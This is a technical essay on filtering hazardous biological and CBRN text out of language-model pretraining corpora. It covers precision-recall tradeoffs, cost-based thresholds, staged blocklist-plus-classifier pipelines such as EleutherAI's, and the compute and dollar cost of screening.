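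A precision-recall curve shows precision, the share of removals that would be correct, at each level of recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 items and a classifier that has 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate. If 10 of the items are positive, its precision is 60%. If only 5 are, precision drops to 33%, but its point on the ROC plot stays the same.

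Random guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate, whatever the recall. On a balanced test set that is 50%, and in the example corpus it is 0.01%. A classifier with 1% precision there is a hundred times as precise as random guessing, even though it sits near the bottom of the plot.

A precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate of its test set. If a researcher chose that base rate when assembling the set, the curve doesn't represent the population to be screened, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out. The odds formula corrects this, and *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to rescale the curve by adjusting precision at each value of recall.

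*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always the right metric when one class is rare, although many textbooks and papers recommend it for all such cases. The paper defines a mistake as a pair of items next to each other in the ranking in which the clean item has the higher score. Correcting any such mistake improves the area under the ROC curve by the same amount, but the area under the precision-recall curve improves more when the pair is near the top of the ranking.

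A metric for a screen should not emphasise high scores, because targets with high scores will be removed anyway and the ones the screen misses have low scores. McDermott and colleagues say that when misses are the more serious error, a metric should favour corrections among low-scoring examples, however rare the targets are.

They also prove that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positives are common. In a pretraining corpus, hazardous text might be fairly common among virology papers and very rare among forum posts. A developer who picked classifiers by this measure could keep improving detection in the papers with little improvement in the forum posts.

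A developer who has decided on a minimum recall can compare how much of the corpus each classifier has to remove to reach it. No single area under a curve is enough to choose a screen.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

A threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Let *m* be the cost of keeping a target document and *w* the cost of removing a clean one. Suppose a document has probability *q* of being a target. Keeping it has an expected cost of *qm*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*w*. Removal is the better choice when

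*qm* ≥ (1 − *q*)*w*, which means *q* ≥ *w* / (*w* + *m*).

If missing a target is as bad as losing 1,000 clean documents, the developer should remove any document with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance (about 0.1%) of being a target, even though a document just above that threshold is almost certainly harmless. If missing a target were only as bad as losing one clean document, the threshold would be 50%.

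Unlike the F1 threshold, this one doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The developer should stop removing documents when the next ones in line contain fewer than one target for every *m*/*w* clean documents. Precision over all removals will be higher than precision at the threshold, because it includes the easy cases near the top. The same rule can be used to choose between the thorough and the timid screen. The thorough one removes 450,000 more targets and about 9.9 million more clean documents, or 22 clean documents per extra target, so it is better if missing a target is worse than losing 22 clean documents.

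*q* is hard to get because a classifier's score is rarely the true probability. A third of EleutherAI's examples are targets, and the scores of a classifier trained on them reflect that proportion. If the scores are accurate for that mix, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only about one in 5,000 in the example corpus. A document would need a score of about 0.84 to reach the threshold of 1/1,001, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag documents well below that threshold.

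A published threshold is weak evidence of a developer's priorities. Read as a probability, Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 would imply that a wrong removal is about 15 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe of a screen for weapons knowledge. EleutherAI's neural classifier used 0.0105, which would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal. But EleutherAI chose that threshold because it removed about 5% of the data for the final training stage, without estimating the harm from either kind of error.

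The harm assigned to each kind of error is a guess, and the actual harm varies between documents. Losing one of ten chemistry textbooks does less damage than losing the only one, and a missed document matters less if the corpus still holds five others with the same content. The rule is still useful because developers who apply it have to state how many lost clean documents would be as bad as one missed target.

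Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used one classifier at two thresholds for two purposes. They wanted a model with little medical knowledge, again as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data and, every so often during training, used some of them to push the model away from that knowledge.

They wanted high recall for the removal, since even a few medical documents left in the corpus can teach the model a lot. They removed the highest-scoring documents, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. This caught 99% of the medical documents in a test set, with a precision of 0.45. They wanted high precision for the second purpose, because any harmless document in that set would train the model against useful knowledge, so they took only the highest-scoring documents that made up 5% of the tokens.

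The table compares these thresholds with the one that maximises F1. Glarou and Jaggi report every figure except the precision in the middle row and the F1 scores in the other two rows, which were calculated from the formula.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for removal | 99% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Maximises F1 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Set for training against | 51% | 0.94 | 0.66 |

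The threshold that maximises F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus, compared with 1% for the threshold used. A third threshold, which would have missed half of the medical documents, also has a higher F1 than the one used. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98, but it doesn't help in choosing among the three because it summarises the classifier's performance across all thresholds.

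Medicine wasn't rare in this corpus. Judging by the figures, roughly 9% of documents were medical, if medical documents are of average length. On that assumption, going from the F1 threshold to the removal threshold removed about six extra clean documents for each extra medical one. That would be a good tradeoff if the subject were really dangerous.

The tradeoff would be much worse for a rare target. The removal threshold has a false positive rate of about 12%. If a classifier for a rarer subject had the same error rates, it would remove about 1.2 trillion tokens of clean text from the example corpus to catch 990,000 targets. Raising recall from 85% to 99% would then remove more than 6,000 additional clean documents for each extra target caught. A developer might still accept that for the most dangerous material, but would do better to look for a classifier with a lower false positive rate.

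## Combining cheap and expensive filters in stages

A classifier accurate enough for a rare target usually takes too much compute to run on billions of documents. A staged filter saves most of that compute by running the classifier only on documents that a faster test has flagged, but any target document the faster test misses never reaches the classifier.

### From word lists to large language models

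String matching takes the least compute. A program searches each document for listed terms. The rules can be fairly elaborate. *Alignment Pretraining* combined text patterns with logical conditions to find discussion of AI. Chen and colleagues scored each document by the density of names from their CBRN list, so one passing mention in a long article counted for little. But string matching ignores context, so it treats a warning about a pathogen much like instructions for growing one.

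fastText, a program from 2016, learns from labelled examples which words matter. It turns each word, and often each pair of neighbouring words, into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the document and computes a score from the average. Averaging discards nearly all the word order, so researchers call this a bag-of-words method. It works well for picking out good web pages. *Luxical* (2025) compared classifiers that cut a sample of 600 billion tokens to its best tenth, and found fastText about as useful as much heavier models. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small language models, also chose fastText for its low running cost, but calls it competitive only "under certain conditions". Looking for good writing in a tenth of the web is also an easier job than looking for one rare subject, so these results may not carry over to a hazard screen.

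Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, take context into account. A transformer encoder reads a passage to describe it rather than continue it, and uses the words on both sides of each token. ModernBERT-large, a widely used encoder, has 395 million parameters. A small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples is more expensive. The most expensive option is a large language model that follows written rules in a prompt and needs no training examples.

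According to Chen and colleagues, fastText takes orders of magnitude less compute than their fine-tuned model, which is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time.

### How much accuracy the extra cost buys

Chen and colleagues compared six methods, some of them variants of each other. The methods included the list of names, fastText, a fine-tuned small model, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a comparison of the predictions of two language models, one of which specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model predicts a document's words much better than the ordinary model does, the document is probably harmful. The prompted Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96. The fine-tuned small model came second with 0.94, and they used it on the whole corpus to save compute.

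The small model's F1 is only 0.02 lower, but that difference doesn't show how many more real target documents it would miss. Both scores come from synthetic answers to exam questions, and F1 weights misses and false positives equally.

Rathi and Radford compared models as the basis for their classifier of medical tokens and found that a model built for the task can beat a larger general one.

| Model under the classifier | Parameters | F1 on web text |
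|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Encoder trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of models trained on the same pages | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, with half the training text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | "113M" | 0.885 |
| Largest pair, used for filtering | "224M" | 0.894 |

Each pair has one model that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, and the classifier uses both. The figure of 224 million parameters appears to be for each model rather than the pair, which would make the final classifier slightly larger than ModernBERT-large. The smallest pair is better evidence because it has 122 million parameters in all, less than a third of ModernBERT-large's, and still scored 0.880.

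The gain seems to come partly from training the models on the kind of text they would later screen. Adding medical papers helped slightly on the mostly academic validation data but not on web pages. Rathi and Radford left each model unchanged and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output, to avoid learning accidental patterns from noisy labels. A developer who fine-tunes all of ModernBERT might get a different ranking.

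When Rathi and Radford had each classifier remove 20% of the tokens, filtering with the more accurate classifiers weakened medical knowledge more for a given loss elsewhere.

A classifier's size can still matter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes classifiers that select factual web pages for training. One with half a billion parameters rejected valuable pages, but running an 8-billion-parameter classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers built a staged filter.

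### EleutherAI's two-stage filter

EleutherAI's screen for biological knowledge is the best-documented staged filter for hazardous text. Its first stage is a blocklist and its second is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-large.

1. **Collecting terms.** Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 target papers and listed the specialised terms in each. The prompt asked for terms that are rare outside scientific writing and ruled out words that COVID had made common, such as "pandemic" and "lockdown".
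2. **Pruning the list.** The same model then looked at each term on its own and rejected those unrelated to biological risk. EleutherAI kept only terms for which target papers, as opposed to general biology papers, supplied at least 40% of the occurrences. This left 6,178 terms.
3. **Matching.** A program checks every document against the list. It keeps documents with fewer than two of the terms and escalates the rest to the classifier.
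4. **Scoring.** ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and scores each one. It removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

EleutherAI illustrates the process with three sentences. The first is about Albert Camus and contains no listed term, so it stays in the corpus. The second advises readers to cover their cough and mentions pathogens, so it goes to the classifier, which keeps it. The third gives the steps for creating a pathogen and also goes to the classifier, which removes it.

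The blocklist escalated 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of all documents, or about one in nine of those escalated. Llama had also labelled about one in nine flagged web documents as targets, although Llama and the classifier may not have picked the same ones. The data for the final training stage contained more science, and the blocklist escalated 9.36% of its documents. With a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier removed 4.96% of all documents in this data and returned the other 4.40% that had been escalated. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.02%.

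The list is biased towards the vocabulary of scientific papers. A forum post that describes a method in everyday words, or in another language, may contain none of the terms, in which case it never reaches the classifier. The list is also broad, because the pruning compared target papers with other biology papers rather than with web text. EleutherAI's published random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces".

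Scoring in chunks makes the classifier less likely to miss a short dangerous passage in a long text, but it also makes long clean documents more likely to be removed. If each clean chunk had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a book of 13 chunks would have a 12% chance of removal. The average document in EleutherAI's main data has about 1,200 tokens and fits into one chunk, so this mostly affects books and long papers.

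The second stage cleared many documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where the blocklist had raised many false alarms. It still removed some by mistake, including a programmer's question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering.

### How errors combine in a series

Let *r*₁ be the share of target documents that the first stage escalates, and *r*₂ the share of those escalated targets that the second stage removes. A target leaves the corpus only if both stages flag it, so

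recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

The screen misses a share (1 − *r*₁) + *r*₁(1 − *r*₂) of targets, where the first term counts targets that never reach the second stage. False positive rates multiply in the same way as recalls. If the first stage escalates a share *f*₁ of clean documents and the second removes a share *f*₂ of those, the screen removes *f*₁ × *f*₂ of all clean documents. Staging works because recalls are close to 1, so their product is only a little lower than either, while false positive rates are small, so their product is far smaller.

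Suppose that in the example corpus the first stage has 98% recall and escalates 8% of all documents. The second has 97% recall on the targets it receives and wrongly removes 5% of the clean documents.

| | Target documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000,000 | 9,999,000,000 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 980,000 | 799,020,000 |
| Removed by the second stage | 950,600 | 39,951,000 |
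| Kept after both stages | 49,400 | 9,959,049,000 |

The screen misses 49,400 targets (20,000 at the first stage and 29,400 at the second), so its recall is about 95%. It also removes 0.4% of the clean documents, about 40 million.

If the developer deleted everything the first stage flagged, the screen would miss only 20,000 targets but remove 799 million clean documents. The second stage keeps about 26,000 clean documents for each additional target it misses. It is worth using unless missing one target is worse than losing 26,000 clean documents.

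Even a perfect second stage would leave the 20,000 targets that the first stage missed. These are also harder to find by checking samples, because only one in 460,000 of the documents that the first stage never escalated is a target, compared with about one in 26,000 of those that the second stage returns. A developer could look first at the near misses, such as documents with exactly one blocklist term, but this wouldn't find targets that contain none.

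The second stage's recall has to be measured on targets that the first stage has escalated. Suppose a developer instead tests each stage separately on all kinds of targets and finds recalls of 98% and 97%. Their combined recall could then be anything from 95%, if the two stages miss entirely different documents, to 97%, if the second would have missed everything the first did. Multiplying the two figures gives 95.06%, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

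Each stage loses some target documents, so three stages with 98% recall each have a combined recall of 94%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a filter whose early stages favor high recall for this reason. All the stages together keep about 95% of the relevant pages and use less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. This filter selects useful text, so losing 5% of the relevant pages only makes the training set slightly smaller. If a hazard screen for the example corpus missed the same share, 50,000 target documents would remain in the training data.

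EleutherAI also had to choose replacements for the documents it removed. In one version of its filter, it used documents that the blocklist had escalated and the classifier had approved, rather than random web pages, to keep the amount of science about the same. But the approved documents include the targets that the classifier missed. In the example, replacing all the removed documents this way would add about 1,600 copies of missed targets to the training data. That is few compared with the 49,400 already there, but the number would rise if the classifier were less accurate.

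### Choosing what to escalate

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), on using language models to process large collections, calls the cheap model the proxy and the expensive one the oracle. The user can set a target for recall, and the system then tries to maximize precision while meeting that target. It treats the oracle's answers as correct. So if a hazard screen met a recall target of 95%, it would find 95% of what the oracle would have flagged, and any hazardous document the oracle overlooked wouldn't count as a miss.

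A filter can also escalate documents that the fast test classifies with low confidence, whether or not it flags them. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), a fast classifier sorts the web pages it scores with high confidence and sends the rest to a language model, whose answers then become training examples for the classifier.

This rule saves money when the quick classifier's confidence is reliable, but it has two drawbacks for a hazard screen. The filter would remove confidently flagged documents without a second check, and many of those could be clean when targets are rare. The feedback also wouldn't correct cases where the quick classifier confidently passes a hazardous document, because those documents never reach the language model. Sending every flagged document to the language model avoids the first problem but not the second.

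### Letting either test remove a document

In a parallel arrangement, a document goes if either test flags it. A target then survives only if both tests miss it. If their misses are independent,

recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂).

The false positive rate follows the same formula, with *f* in place of *r*. Tests with recalls of 98% and 97% would together miss 600 of the million targets in the example corpus, compared with 49,400 in series. But if the first test flagged 8% of clean documents and the second 5%, the screen would remove 12.6% of the clean text instead of 0.4%. The 12.6% is probably an overestimate, because the 5% applied to escalated documents, which are harder to judge than ordinary pages. The arrangement also saves little computing, since the second test must still run on the 92% of documents that the first didn't flag.

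Maini and colleagues used a parallel screen to catch as much unsafe text as possible. They scored each text with a small fine-tuned encoder and with a prompted 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, and took the higher score. The rates below are calculated from their published counts for about 3,000 texts, counting a text as unsafe if GPT-4o-mini gave it a score of 1 or more.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate |
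|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 77.5% | 7.5% |
| Prompted Qwen 2.5 | 89.4% | 24.4% |
| Higher of the two scores | 95.1% | 26.3% |

Compared with Qwen alone, the combination missed fewer than half as many unsafe texts and wrongly flagged only slightly more safe ones. It still missed 4.9%, about twice the 2.4% that independent errors would give, so some texts seem to be hard for both tests. Their false alarms overlapped as well, which kept the false positive rate below the 30% expected from independent errors. The size of the overlap is uncertain because the published counts are slightly inconsistent. The combined screen gave 23 safe texts the highest score, but the separate tests gave it to only 11.

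Ordinary quality filtering is often parallel too, because a page has to pass every rule to stay. *FLUX* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text, reports that adding a standard set of document filters, including a list of bad words, cut the number of tokens by 44.8%. Much of that text was presumably poor, but the figure shows how quickly removals add up when failing any one rule is enough to remove a page.

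Parallel flagging makes most sense when the extra test has very few false positives and catches documents that the main test tends to miss. Chen and colleagues hoped their list of CBRN names would do this when they added it to the fine-tuned classifier, but it didn't consistently improve the trade-off between removing CBRN knowledge and preserving knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the harmful documents that contained those names.

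### When a second stage does more harm than good

Chen and colleagues also tried running the fine-tuned classifier first and the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet second. This combination did worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone, although Sonnet had come first in the comparison of classifiers. The model trained on the filtered data even scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the test documents were unrealistic or that harm was difficult to define in a prompt, and they went back to using the fine-tuned classifier alone.

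The algebra makes part of this result less surprising. At a given first-stage threshold, the second stage can only return flagged documents to the corpus, so it can't catch additional targets, and it makes the screen worse if it misjudges many real ones. It therefore needs to be accurate on the documents the first stage flags, which the synthetic test didn't measure. The algebra doesn't explain why the score rose above the unfiltered model's, but that may have been partly chance.

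EleutherAI had a better result. On tests of knowledge related to biological threats, its models averaged 39.7% without screening, 29.9% with the blocklist alone and 30.5% with both stages. On general tests, they averaged 55.5% with the blocklist alone and 57.4% with both stages. The differences between one stage and two are small and come from single models, but the second stage doesn't seem to have restored much dangerous knowledge.

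EleutherAI's first stage was a blocklist that flagged mostly clean documents, so the second-stage classifier had many to return. Its threshold of 0.0105 meant that it returned only documents with scores close to zero. Anthropic's first stage was already a good classifier, so the second probably had fewer clean documents to return and more real targets that it could let through by mistake. A developer whose first-stage classifier is already fairly precise may do better to use the extra compute to improve it.

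## What screening costs in compute and money

Screening a corpus with a small classifier usually takes less than 1% of the compute needed to train a large model on it. Screening can still occupy the hardware for much longer than you would expect from that figure, and related work such as labelling and repeated runs can cost more than the classifier itself.

### Counting operations

A neural network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token it reads, so a network with *P* parameters needs about 2*PD* FLOPs to read *D* tokens. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network. This takes about twice as much computing as reading, because it calculates one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the activations, as *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) explains for an image classifier. Training on *D* tokens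 therefore takes about 6*PD* FLOPs. Both formulas go back to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, and researchers still use them to compare methods of choosing training data, for example in *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026).

Suppose a classifier with *p* parameters reads *S* tokens, and the developer then trains a model with *P* parameters on *T* tokens. Dividing one cost by the other gives

screening compute / training compute = 2*pS* / 6*PT* = ⅓ × (*p*/*P*) × (*S*/*T*).

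If the classifier is a hundredth of the model's size and processes the same text, screening takes 0.33% as much compute as training. With the same classifier and a model ten times larger, it takes 0.033%.

Relative to training, the same classifier can therefore take a lot of compute for a research group and very little for a large developer. By the formula, running Rathi and Radford's 9-billion-parameter labeller over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken 1.7 times as much compute as training their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take about 4% of the training compute. Their small classifier, which probably has about 450 million parameters in all, would take 8% of the training compute for their largest model and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

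Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *P* is the number of parameters used per token. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. Running its developers' 8-billion-parameter classifier once over its training text would therefore take almost 90% as much compute as training on that text.

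The last factor, *S*/*T*, is large when a developer screens text that never reaches the model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the filter for educational web pages behind FineWeb-Edu, which kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A hazard screen run before such a filter would process more than eleven times as much text as one run after it. Screening for hazards last therefore makes sense, although any text the developer later brings back will need screening too. Training on the same documents more than once lowers the ratio, because the classifier has to process each document only once.

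### EleutherAI's account

EleutherAI published a breakdown of the compute for its biological knowledge screen. For these figures, EleutherAI assumed that both stages, the blocklist and the ModernBERT classifier, ran on all the training data.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of screening |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
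| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Filtering the main pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Filtering the data for the final stage | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total, as published | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% |

Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, and screening added 0.83% to that. In another version, EleutherAI deleted everything the blocklist flagged in the main data and used the classifier only for the final stage, which reduced the added compute to 0.61%.

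About two thirds of the screening compute went on labelling documents and generating synthetic ones. This amount doesn't grow with the corpus, since a developer with twenty times as much text could use the same classifier. Together with training the classifier, it would be about 0.004% of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Running the classifier takes more compute as the corpus grows, but even for EleutherAI's fairly small model it took only 0.25% of the compute used for training.

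The percentage also depends on how EleutherAI counted training compute. It measured 8.32*PD* FLOPs rather than the standard 6*PD*, mainly because it saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Measured against 6*PD*, the same screen would have added 1.2%. Published percentages are therefore comparable only when they count training compute the same way.

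However, the screening total may be too high. EleutherAI states that the backward pass takes as much compute as reading, which would make training 4*PD*, and it seems to have repeated this mistake in its filtering estimate. The blocklist sent 8.42% of the main documents to the classifier, or about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length. By the 2*PD* rule, a 395-million-parameter classifier needs 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to read them, about half the published figure. Counting reading as half of 8.32*PD* gives exactly the published 6.92 × 10¹⁹. The escalated documents could also have been twice as long as average, but the exact match makes the mistake a more likely explanation.

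The largest entry is doubtful too. EleutherAI lists Llama 3.3 70B in its table as the source of the synthetic documents, but its description of the method has an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewriting the papers. If EleutherAI used the smaller model, the entry is about nine times too high. These doubts don't change the conclusion that screening takes little compute.

### Why GPU time can tell a different story

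Developers pay for time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this arithmetic, rather than for FLOPs. EleutherAI mentions in a footnote that its complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering used about 18% as much GPU time as training. EleutherAI doesn't make this comparison itself.

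EleutherAI's training reached 558 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU. At that speed, the two filtering jobs in the table would have taken about 38 GPU-hours, and all the screening, including labelling, would have taken 130 GPU-hours.

EleutherAI doesn't explain the gap, but several causes are plausible. The blocklist runs on CPUs, and EleutherAI leaves it out of the FLOP count because it takes so little compute. But if it ran on the same machines as the classifier, the GPUs may have sat idle in the meantime. The run may also have included reading and writing the files. Small classifiers often use GPUs inefficiently, especially when documents vary widely in length. EleutherAI trained its classifier with 32-bit numbers, and if it also ran the classifier that way, each operation would have been slower than in the 16-bit format it used for the language model.

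Hardware efficiency is often low outside the main training run. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian language model, reports that one later training stage ran at about 8% of the hardware's theoretical maximum, partly because of extra data-dependent processing. EleutherAI reached 56% when training its models, but its own FLOP count implies that its filtering run reached less than 1%.

Screening can be much faster than that. The FineWeb-Edu classifier screened 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 H100-hours, or 2.5 billion tokens per GPU-hour. EleutherAI's pipeline screened about 190 million per GPU-hour, even though most of those tokens never reached its classifier. FineWeb-Edu's screening was less demanding because its classifier is smaller and is built on a model that accepts at most 512 tokens at once. It may therefore have scored long pages by their opening paragraphs. That is reasonable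 for judging whether a page is educational, but a hazard screen that did the same would miss dangerous content further down.

FLOP counts are useful for comparing designs before building them. To estimate a budget, a developer should time the whole pipeline on a small part of the corpus and scale up the result.

### The bill for the example corpus

Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on all 10 trillion tokens of the example corpus takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6*PD* rule. The table compares this with the compute needed for three ways of screening the corpus.

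| Job | FLOPs | Share of training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 2.9 million | $8.0 million |
| 400-million-parameter classifier on every token | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.19% | 5,600 | $15,000 |
| Same classifier on the 8% that a blocklist escalates | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.015% | 440 | $1,200 |
| 70-billion-parameter labeller on every token | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 970,000 | $2.7 million |

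The GPU-hours are calculated at 400 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU, which is about what Minder and colleagues sustained when training their models on Nvidia GH200 chips. The dollar figures use a price of $2.74 per H100-hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports this price from an index of actual rentals in mid-October 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, which would make every bill in the table 29% higher.

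Using the blocklist only to reduce the amount of text a small classifier processes saves about $14,000, which is little for a model this large. Dropping the blocklist would be worth that extra cost to find the targets it misses, although it would also raise the false positive rate. Staging saves much more when the second stage is expensive. Running the 70-billion-parameter labeller on the whole corpus would cost $2.7 million, while running it on only the escalated 8% would cost about $210,000, or 2.7% of the cost of training.

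The screening figures are probably too low, because they assume that a classifier uses the hardware as efficiently as a training run. At the rate EleutherAI's pipeline achieved, the two-stage screen would take about 52,000 GPU-hours and cost $143,000. This is about 120 times the figure in the table, but still less than 2% of the cost of training.

Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. By late November, renting a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, cost $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Costs reported in GPU-hours on a named chip stay useful for longer.

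### What other pipelines report

Few developers publish how much GPU time their hazard screens use, so most available figures come from filters built for other purposes. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes one of the largest. Essential AI used a language model with half a billion parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents by subject, page type, difficulty and quality. The job took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X chips.

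Prompting a large model is even slower. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested language models on detecting money laundering in bank transactions. The tests took about 2,840 GPU-hours, including reruns after crashes, to process 24.9 billion input tokens.

| Work | Purpose | Tokens read | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Educational quality | 15 trillion | 6,000 (H100) | 2.5 billion |
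| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Topic and quality labels | 24 trillion | 90,000 (MI300X) | 270 million |
| EleutherAI | Hazardous biology | 550 billion | 2,880 (H100) | 190 million |
| *AMLworld-Compact* | Money laundering | 24.9 billion | 2,840 (H100 and H200) | 8.8 million |

The last column is calculated from the others. The chips and tasks differ, so only the large differences mean much. For comparison, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) estimates that Meta's Llama 4 models trained on 8 to 9 million tokens per GPU-hour. In *AMLworld-Compact*, large models that reasoned before answering processed text no faster than that.

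Prompted models need more compute than the 2*PD* formula suggests, partly because they write their answers. The formula covers only reading, after which a classifier can give a score at once. A prompted model must also generate text one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. When Essential AI replaced a 32-billion-parameter model with one of half a billion parameters, 64 times smaller, labelling became only 3.6 times faster with the same prompt and answers. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and removing the instructions, which the small model no longer needed after training, added a further factor of 1.4. Together, these changes raised the rate from 1.4 to 70 documents per second on each GPU. At the original rate, the whole job would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours.

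Longer answers also cost more. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, estimates that running an open-weight model on rented, fully occupied hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 791-token answer for each of the 10 billion documents in the example corpus would cost $0.9 million to $2.8 million in total. 51-token answers for the same documents would cost $60,000 to $180,000.

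The choice of model affects compute even among large models. In *PersianAnonymizer* (2026), a project to find personal data in Persian messages, the fastest of three models labelled 225,000 messages in 16 minutes on eight H200 GPUs, and the slowest took 92 minutes. At these rates, 10 billion messages would take about 95,000 GPU-hours with the fastest model and 545,000 with the slowest. Web documents are probably longer and would take more time.

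Whether 90,000 GPU-hours is a lot depends on the model the text is for. It is more than a third of the 250,000 that *EngGPT2* reports for all its training, although that figure is for older, slower chips, and about 1% of the 7.4 million H100-hours that Meta reported for two of its Llama 4 models.

### Testing the filter by training models

Some of the best-documented pipelines were published without GPU times for scoring, and testing the choices behind them may have taken more compute than the scoring did. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, scored every document with three quality classifiers and sorted the corpus into 20 groups by score. To find out which groups helped, they continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens on a mixture that included the group being tested. Each run takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs by the 6*PD* rule. Twenty runs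 would take 4.8 × 10²², more than EleutherAI used to train a complete model.

Marin took a similar approach with much smaller models. It sorted its documents by topic and quality, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to use each kind, as Held describes. Neither project screened for hazards, but a hazard screen needs such tests too, because a classifier's score on labelled examples doesn't show what the trained model will know. EleutherAI trained several full models to find out, under a computing contract worth $476,000. Its filtering run would cost about $7,900 at the October 2026 price.

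Published compute totals often leave out screening. *Search From the Start* (2026), a study of a new way to train language models, reports its GPU-hours for pretraining and states clearly that they exclude annotating the text and various test runs. A reader who used that total to plan a repeat of the project would budget too little.

### Labels, changes of rule and retraining

In EleutherAI's account, labelled examples already exist, since WMDP had collected its papers. A developer with a new target has to pay for them. *Which Model Shall I Choose?* (2023) put the cost at 7.2 cents per example when GPT-3 suggested the labels and an in-house expert checked them. At that rate, a training set the size of EleutherAI's would cost about $14,000, but the rate is probably far too low for hazardous science. If an expert who costs $100 an hour spends five minutes on each document, 2,000 labels cost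 nearly $17,000, more than running a small classifier over the entire example corpus at full efficiency. Checking the result by reading samples of the screened corpus costs extra.

The definition of the target may also change after the first run. If only the threshold changes, the developer can reuse the old scores, which take up about 40 gigabytes for 10 billion documents. But a staged filter has no classifier scores for documents that its first stage didn't flag, so if the developer broadens the blocklist, they have to search the whole corpus again and run the classifier on the newly flagged documents. A new kind of target requires new labels and usually a new classifier.

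Essential AI's stored labels are meant to reduce the computation that such changes require. To collect mathematical text, the company ran a specialised classifier only on the 116 million documents labelled as mathematics, whereas an earlier project, FineMath, ran its classifier on 7.1 billion documents. A developer with a new concern about virology could start from the documents labelled as biology or medicine. Screening would then miss any hazardous page with the wrong subject label, just as it would miss a page that a blocklist failed to flag.

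Repeating the labelling with more classifiers can take more compute than training when the models being trained are small. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studied how unsafe images in the training data affect image generators. Classifying 7.94 million images took about 370 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,581 for training the models. In a later round, the researchers ran three more classifiers on the same images and all four on another 1.5 million. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for that round's training.

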